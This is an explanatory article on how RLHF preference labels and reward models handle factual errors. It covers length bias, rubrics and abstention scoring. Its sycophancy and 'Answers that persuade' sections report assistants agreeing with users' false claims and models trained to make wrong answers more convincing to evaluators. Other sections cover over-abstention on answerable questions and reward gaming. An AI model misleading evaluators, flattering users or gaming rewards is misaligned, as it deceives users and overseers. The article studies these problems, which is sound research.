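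Pooling the labels probably explains part of the shortfall. In the first study, the team combined four labels per text by majority and averaged them if they split two against two. If each annotator independently catches 30% of errors, at least one of the four would catch 76% of them, but the combined labels would reflect only about 22%, because an annotator who spots a mistake is often outvoted.

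Real annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same biases, which checks based on agreement wouldn't remove.

Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores. A third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and these ratings correlated with overall quality at 0.68. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run in either direction, since good answers may come across as more assertive. Including "persuasive" in the question makes this more likely, because raters may find an answer persuasive when it is correct.

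The hidden instructions are somewhat better evidence that tone matters. Cautious answers scored lowest, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than answers written without an instruction. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusal was the factor that lowered scores most in the first study.

The two studies suggest that a graded overall score gives factual errors too little weight, and that a binary error label is also biased, even though annotators judge errors directly when they assign it. The evidence is limited because the models date from 2023 and had 6 to 52 billion parameters, the texts covered only three tasks, and each text had few annotators. Neither study recorded how serious an error was.

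Annotators also often disagree about correctness in later data. In HelpSteer2, their correctness ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 42% of cases, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

Length can also make an answer seem more factual. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Before seeing any answers, participants rated the importance of factual and informative responses at 88.7 out of 100 on average, second only to helpfulness. Later, they tended to judge their chosen answers as more factual and informative when those answers were longer than the alternatives. The number of names and figures per 100 words made almost no difference.

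These results concern what makes an answer seem factual, since neither length nor the density of names and figures measures truth. Among answers to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for other features.

### How much a serious error costs

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether people penalise serious factual errors more than minor ones. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions, most with deliberate flaws, and edited the results by hand. Minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

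Crowdworkers compared the versions in 5,280 pairings, with ties allowed. Twenty "expert" annotators judged 200 of the pairings under the same instructions. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the topics.

Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, which are used in chess and based on a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry model. The table uses those ratings to show how often a correct answer of about 100 words would beat each of the other versions, counting a tie as half a win.

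| Other version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% |

Crowdworkers penalised major factual errors about as much as minor ones or bad grammar, and less than they penalised a correct answer for being short. Based on their ratings, a 100-word answer with several major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 58% of the time, compared with 31% based on experts' ratings.

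The experts' percentages are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Their preference for a correct answer over one with several major errors is too strong to be chance, but the difference between major and minor errors is less certain.

Many crowdworkers may have chosen carelessly, since their agreement with the experts was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance. But random choices would weaken every preference, so carelessness doesn't explain why length mattered more to crowdworkers than major errors did.

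A reward model that exactly reproduced the crowdworkers' choices would score a correct answer 0.38 above one with several major errors, and 0.70 above a shorter correct answer. Reinforcement learning would then give more reward for the extra 50 words than for removing the errors. Asking annotators for a price might give serious errors more weight, as Whitfill and Slocum's results on substance and style suggest, but only among annotators who notice them.

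Reward models can also prefer different styles from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' choices with human ones on pairs of answers designed to isolate particular features of style. The researchers traced the models' biases to differences between chosen and rejected answers in their training data. Further training on pairs designed to correct the biases reduced the average mismatch with people by only 6.9%.

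### Answers that agree with the user

Annotators may also prefer a false answer because it agrees with something the user has said, which could help explain sycophancy in assistants. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, then measured how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices.

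Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. GPT-4 labeled which answers were more truthful, so any false statements it missed would have distorted the result.

The team also tested how people respond to well-written answers that confirm a user's mistake. People tended to prefer truthful answers but sometimes chose the sycophantic ones.

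In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) took into account that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They studied HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. They used an AI grader to classify users' claims and measure how far each answer agreed with those claims. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

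The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

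On factual matters, annotators favoured agreement more when the user was right than when the evidence was disputed, which is consistent with caring about accuracy. However, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that supported invalid claims about morals or relationships. The results that Bhattacharjee and colleagues highlight don't include false factual claims, such as a user insisting that a double dose of paracetamol is safe. Such claims would most directly test whether annotators put agreement ahead of accuracy.

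Some of the differences between datasets may come from how people understood their task. Chatbot Arena voters may choose the answer they personally like, whereas HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer while imagining that they had written the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. But they warn that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model trained on appropriate agreement may learn to reward agreement in general.

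Training can turn a weak preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another, their formula for the ideal result of training becomes:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(strength × gap)

How often an assistant agrees with false claims after training depends on how often it did so before, how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and the reward gap, which is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting the user. If annotators prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the gap is about 0.24.

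| Agreement before training | After training, strength 1 | After training, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

A small bias in the labels does fairly little harm to an assistant that reliably corrects a false belief, but it can make one that often accepts the belief much worse. In practice, rewards vary within each group of answers, and strong training can favour agreement because a few agreeing answers score unusually high. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they considered.

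Sycophancy can also begin before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version sometimes did, including those tuned only on example answers.

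Information about the user can increase an assistant's sycophancy without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The sycophancy of an assistant, including the updated GPT-4o, is therefore not a reliable measure of bias in the preference labels used to train it.

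### Answers that persuade

Training on human approval might also make an assistant's wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long stories. A small Llama 2 model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Human evaluators, who could consult the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

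One team trained a model with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena preferences. Evaluators' approval of its answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. On programming problems, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little improvement in accuracy. The reward there, however, came from two simple tests of the code, which the team chose to imitate how people check programs.

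Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story experiment gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not check an argument against the text. Wen's team told the critics that these limits were part of the design, because human judges also work with limited information.

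Chandna and colleagues repeated the training after giving both models the full stories, switching to a newer Llama model and adding step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the last two changes but not the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories were essential to the improvement.

They didn't repeat the test with human evaluators, so the remaining wrong answers may still have become more convincing. Their result also covers only one of Wen's three set-ups. But it shows that a reward model trained on ordinary preferences can make an assistant more accurate when the reward model has the evidence to judge an answer.

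### When preferences follow correctness

People can also judge correctness better when the evidence is easy to use, as in Bansal's question about Manchester United's top scorer. Wen's evaluators had the evidence too, but it was a story of about 5,000 tokens, and they had three minutes to use it. They misjudged 40.8% of the model's answers even before the preference training.

Whether people choose a wrong answer also depends on its other qualities, such as length. In Wu and Aji's study, crowdworkers slightly favoured a correct answer over an equally long one with major errors, but favoured the wrong answer when the correct one was half as long. A reward model can therefore learn to accept false statements in long or polished answers, even if many of the labels it is trained on favour the correct answer.

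Benchmarks can test how much a reward model has learned about correctness. PPE Correctness, for example, tests whether reward models can identify correct answers in areas such as mathematics, general knowledge and programming. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that its 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 on this benchmark, higher than several other open reward models. The researchers conclude that their model recognises correctness "to some extent" and doesn't rely only on style or politeness.

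Like a RewardBench score, accuracy on exam questions doesn't show whether a reward model penalises serious errors more than minor ones. A model that does well on exam questions might still give a high score to a long answer about paracetamol that contains 20 true statements and one dangerous dose.

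## Asking about correctness separately

An overall preference mixes accuracy with tone, length and layout, so some developers ask annotators about accuracy in a separate question. Annotators can give a yes-or-no label to the whole answer, rate its correctness on a scale, or mark each sentence that contains an error. They can also split the answer into single claims and record what share are true. Which of two answers ranks higher can depend on the measure used.

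### Ten claims against three

Suppose answer A makes ten claims about paracetamol, one per sentence. Nine are true, and the tenth gives twice the safe dose. Answer B makes three claims, all true. An annotator who checks every claim would record one false claim in A and none in B.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a factual error? | Yes | No | B |
| Correctness rating, 0 to 4 | 0 to 3, depending on the annotator | 4 | B |
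| Sentence marks (+1 or −1), added up | 8 | 3 | A |
| Sentence marks, averaged | 0.8 | 1.0 | B |
| Share of true claims | 90% | 100% | B |

Adding up the sentence marks gives the dangerous answer, A, a higher score than B, because its nine true sentences outweigh its one false one. The other measures rank B higher, but the danger of A's mistake has little effect on them. If A's only mistake were the year the drug first went on sale, every figure except perhaps the rating would stay the same.

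A third answer, C, makes three claims and gets that year wrong. Its share of true claims is 67%, against 90% for A, so this measure ranks the answer with an overdose above the one with a wrong date. The yes-or-no label can't separate the two, since both contain an error. A rating could put C ahead, but that depends on the annotator. One person might give A a 3 because it is mostly correct, and another might give it a 0 because of the dose.

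Developers could have annotators grade each error and subtract more points for serious ones. If every true sentence earns 1 point, the wrong dose needs a penalty of more than 6 to put A below B. If A had 20 true sentences, the penalty would have to exceed 17. Enough harmless true sentences can therefore offset any fixed penalty. Giving the lowest score to every answer with a dangerous error would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide which errors are dangerous.

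### From several labels to one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise. Developers can train a reward model for each quality and take a weighted sum of the scores, or train one model with several outputs and combine them.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, took the first approach. Their model, a version of Google's T5, answered ambiguous factual questions using supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, statements that the passages contradicted or didn't support, and missing information. The team trained one reward model on each kind of mark and combined them:

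reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness

The factuality model gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The reward arrives at the end of the sentence, which makes it easier to trace to a particular statement during training. If the model judged every sentence correctly, the factuality rewards would total 4 for answer A and 1.5 for answer B. On their own, they would favour answer A, which contains the overdose, but the other two rewards and the penalty for moving away from the starting model would also count.

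Separate labels still did better than overall preferences. After training on examples alone, 74.9% of the model's sentences passed the factuality model's check. Reinforcement learning raised this to 78.1% with overall preferences and 81.6% with the three separate rewards. This comparison unfairly favors the separate rewards, because the same factuality model supplied one of them. However, workers who marked errors in answers to 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors after training with separate rewards.

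Overall quality improved less clearly. Workers preferred answers from the model trained on separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and answers from the model trained on preferences in 24.5%, and they rated the rest as ties. If they judged the same 200 questions, chance could easily explain that difference.

Removing one reward at a time gives stronger evidence that factuality needs its own signal. Without the factuality reward, the share of sentences that passed the check fell from 82.5% to 64.0% on the development questions. This was below the 73.5% from before reinforcement learning, so training only for relevance and completeness had made the answers less accurate. Without the relevance reward, answers grew 76% longer, and the model copied large parts of the passages.

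The weights also affect accuracy indirectly. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the others fixed, the share of sentences that passed rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, while average length grew by almost half. A developer who adjusts the weights to get shorter answers may therefore get less accurate ones.

The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models gave better results on the same data than more accurate ones. The evidence is weak because the paper used other reward models instead of people to judge the assistants, and the one for factuality was itself right 77.8% of the time.

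### Rules judged one at a time

DeepMind asked narrower questions when it trained Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. A single reward model covered all the rules. It took a rule and a conversation as input and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken the rule.

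Specific questions produced more consistent labels than a general one. When raters judged the same conversations, their agreement on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for a single rule against harmful statements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the specific rules also ranked a rule-breaking conversation as riskier than a harmless one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general classifier trained on the same labels.

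These figures concern harmful language, so they don't show that asking about factual errors improves agreement by as much. Sparrow's "correctness" rules covered only certain kinds of false statement, such as claiming to have a body. Raters can judge that claim without looking anything up, but they may have to do research to check a claim about a drug dose.

Glaese and colleagues trained the chatbot on the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, after putting both on the same scale. Training on preferences alone made the chatbot more popular with raters but made it break more rules. When it was trained on both scores and chose among eight candidate answers, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so.

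The team also gave the preference scores an approximate zero point, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. Raters could mark all the answers in a comparison as poor, and an extra loss term then pushed those answers' scores below zero. Two dangerous answers could therefore both lose points if the rater recognised the danger.

### One model with five outputs

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five ratings and another to predict helpfulness alone.

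| RewardBench category | Helpfulness only | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Chat-Hard | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Reasoning | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Overall | 93.0 | 92.4 |

The extra ratings brought no overall gain, but the 0.6-point difference is too small to show that they did harm. The five-output model ranks answers by a weighted sum of its predictions, so its result also depends partly on the weights. The helpfulness ratings probably already contain much of the information about correctness, because the same annotators rated both for the same answer.

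RewardBench's only category for correctness covers mathematics and coding, whereas its successor, RewardBench 2, also has one for factual accuracy. A model that scores higher than another on RewardBench can score lower in the new factuality category. In results that Liu and colleagues report for Skywork-Reward-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model called INF-ORM scored 95.1 on RewardBench and 74.1 on factuality, while one of their own models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.7 and 79.8. A small lead on RewardBench is therefore poor evidence about factual accuracy.

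### What "I don't know" should score

An answer that makes no claim, such as "I don't know", can get opposite yes-or-no labels depending on what annotators are asked. It does as well as a correct answer if they mark whether it contains an error, but as badly as a false one if they mark whether it is correct.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the second kind of scoring encourages models to state plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Subtracting 3 points for a wrong answer reverses this:

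0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

Abstaining still scores 0, so it is now the better choice. With a penalty of k, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds k / (k + 1), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in the question. (Their text pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%, to score assistants that answer from a collection of documents.

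The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers, but it is the same whether the model gets a drug dose or a year wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

Critics have questioned whether incentives are the main cause. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model has no mechanism for detecting when it lacks grounds for a claim, so rewarding abstention can't teach it when to abstain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the milder point that Kalai's team names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't use experiments to separate their effects.

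A later experiment counts against the stronger objection. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow whatever accuracy target the prompt stated. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Skipping questions at random would have left its accuracy about the same, so the model must use some information about which answers are likely to be wrong, even if that is only which kinds of question are hard.

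Earlier attempts had failed partly because of a common step in reinforcement learning. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, then divides the difference by the standard deviation. If half the answers are wrong and half are abstentions, a wrong answer then counts as −1 and an abstention as +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9. He and colleagues dropped the division so that a larger penalty would have a larger effect.

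Penalties can also make a model abstain too much. *TruthRL* (2025) introduced a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an uncertain one and −1 for a wrong one. According to *KARL* (2026), fixed rewards like these can make a model abstain so often early on that training never recovers. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts get the same reward, so the algorithm has no difference to learn from.

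The effect varies between models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B gave wrong answers 10.3% of the time, down from 32.5%, and abstained on 41.0% of questions. Granite-3.3-2B, trained with the same reward, abstained on every question.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even when a model knows many of the answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering everything loses 0.6 points per question on average, so training makes abstention more likely on all questions, including those the model would get right. As the model answers less often, training provides less evidence that some answers would earn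 points. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also weakens. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, abstention spread within ten training steps to questions the model could still solve.

Their proof depends on conditions that may not hold for ordinary language models, and the model He's team trained still answered about half the questions at the strictest target. To avoid this problem, Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and report its confidence, c, from 0 to 1. The model receives a confidence score of 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong, plus a separate reward for being correct. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, its confidence score averages 0.79 when it reports 0.3 and 0.43 when it reports 0.9, so it scores higher by reporting its confidence accurately. The developer can later hide low-confidence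 answers and set a stricter threshold for medical questions without retraining.

A model that is unsure of an exact answer can also give a less precise one. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, score a wrong date −1, an abstention 0, a correct day 1 and a correct year about 0.54. A model that is 30% sure of a birth date but 95% sure of the year would average −0.4 if it gave the full date and 0.46 if it gave only the year. Training four models to give the most precise answer they could support raised their accuracy on dates by 9 to 42 percentage points, counting a correct year as correct. However, a date that is off by a day gets the same score as one that is off by a century.

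### Helping annotators check

A penalty for errors works only if someone detects them. Suppose annotators catch 30% of wrong answers and mark the rest correct. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then pass 79% of the time. With a penalty of 3, it would score 0.79 − 0.21 × 3, or 0.16 points on average, so the scoring would reward guessing again. Annotators would have to catch more than about 36% of errors for the penalty to discourage this guess.

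Telling annotators to look things up may not be enough to make them catch errors. Hosking and colleagues gave their crowdworkers this instruction, but the crowdworkers still marked far fewer errors in assertive answers than the researchers found.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three sets of preference pairs, with more help each time, and measured the effect on a reward model's average benchmark score.

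| Help for annotators | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and AI models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

AI models wrote the notes, which covered the type of task, how objective or controversial the judgement was, and what a good answer needed. The three sets contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them before the new labelling differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from the notes alone is barely larger than that difference, but the gain from the full protocol is much larger.

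Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about the labels, because they don't show what share of the labels became correct or how many of the corrections concerned facts. The full protocol also combined search with AI assistance and detailed rules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of search. In a related test, having AI models filter the pairs without human guidance raised the score by only 0.1 points.

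Developers can also show annotators the evidence for an answer. Sparrow displayed a passage from the web beside its answer, and raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it. They judged 78% of the answers that came with evidence to be both plausible and supported. Checking an answer against a passage is easier than checking it from scratch, but a passage can support a false answer. For example, an answer that recommends twice the safe dose of a drug would count as supported if the passage came from a web forum that recommended the same dose.

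Glaese and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest that training did not reduce violations of the rule against medical advice partly because their chatbot, Sparrow, often found convincing search results for its medical and financial answers. Some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 conversations. They judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but the questions weren't chosen to be difficult.

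More skilled annotators may catch more errors without such tools. In Wu and Aji's experiment, annotators with a master's degree penalised serious errors more than crowdworkers did. A pharmacist might do better still on a question about doses.

A rubric lets an expert record how serious an error is before anyone judges the answers. For a question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, the right limit could be worth 10 points, a warning about liver damage 2 and a clear layout 1. An answer with the wrong limit could then earn at most 3 points, and one with the right limit would earn at least 10. Annotators or AI judges could apply the rubric to thousands of answers without deciding each time how much the dose matters.

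Rubrics have gaps, however. An answer that gave the right limit and then wrongly said the drug was safe with any amount of alcohol would lose no points if the rubric didn't mention alcohol. Scoring can also be unreliable, as Yang and colleagues found when lawyers scored legal answers against rubrics.

Where the right answer is known, a program or an AI judge can check it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 to answers that are correct or openly uncertain and 0 to incorrect ones. Under this rule, a model could get the full reward by always claiming uncertainty. A penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages this, and with a moderate penalty the model stayed as accurate as before. But Kalai and colleagues warn that AI judges sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which would give it the same reward as a right one.

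Wu and colleagues paid workers $1.65 per question for about six minutes of work, whether the workers marked errors or stated preferences, and conclude that detailed marks cost no more than preferences. In those six minutes, however, a worker either marked errors in one answer or compared four answers, which gave six pairs. The marking task also included writing a corrected answer, so marking alone would have been quicker. At $1.65 per answer, marking 10,000 answers once each would cost $16,500.

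Asking many separate questions adds work. When Glaese's team checked conversations against every harm rule, each rater judged at most five rules per conversation, to avoid fatigue, and two raters judged each rule. Checking all 23 of Sparrow's rules this way would take at least ten raters per conversation.
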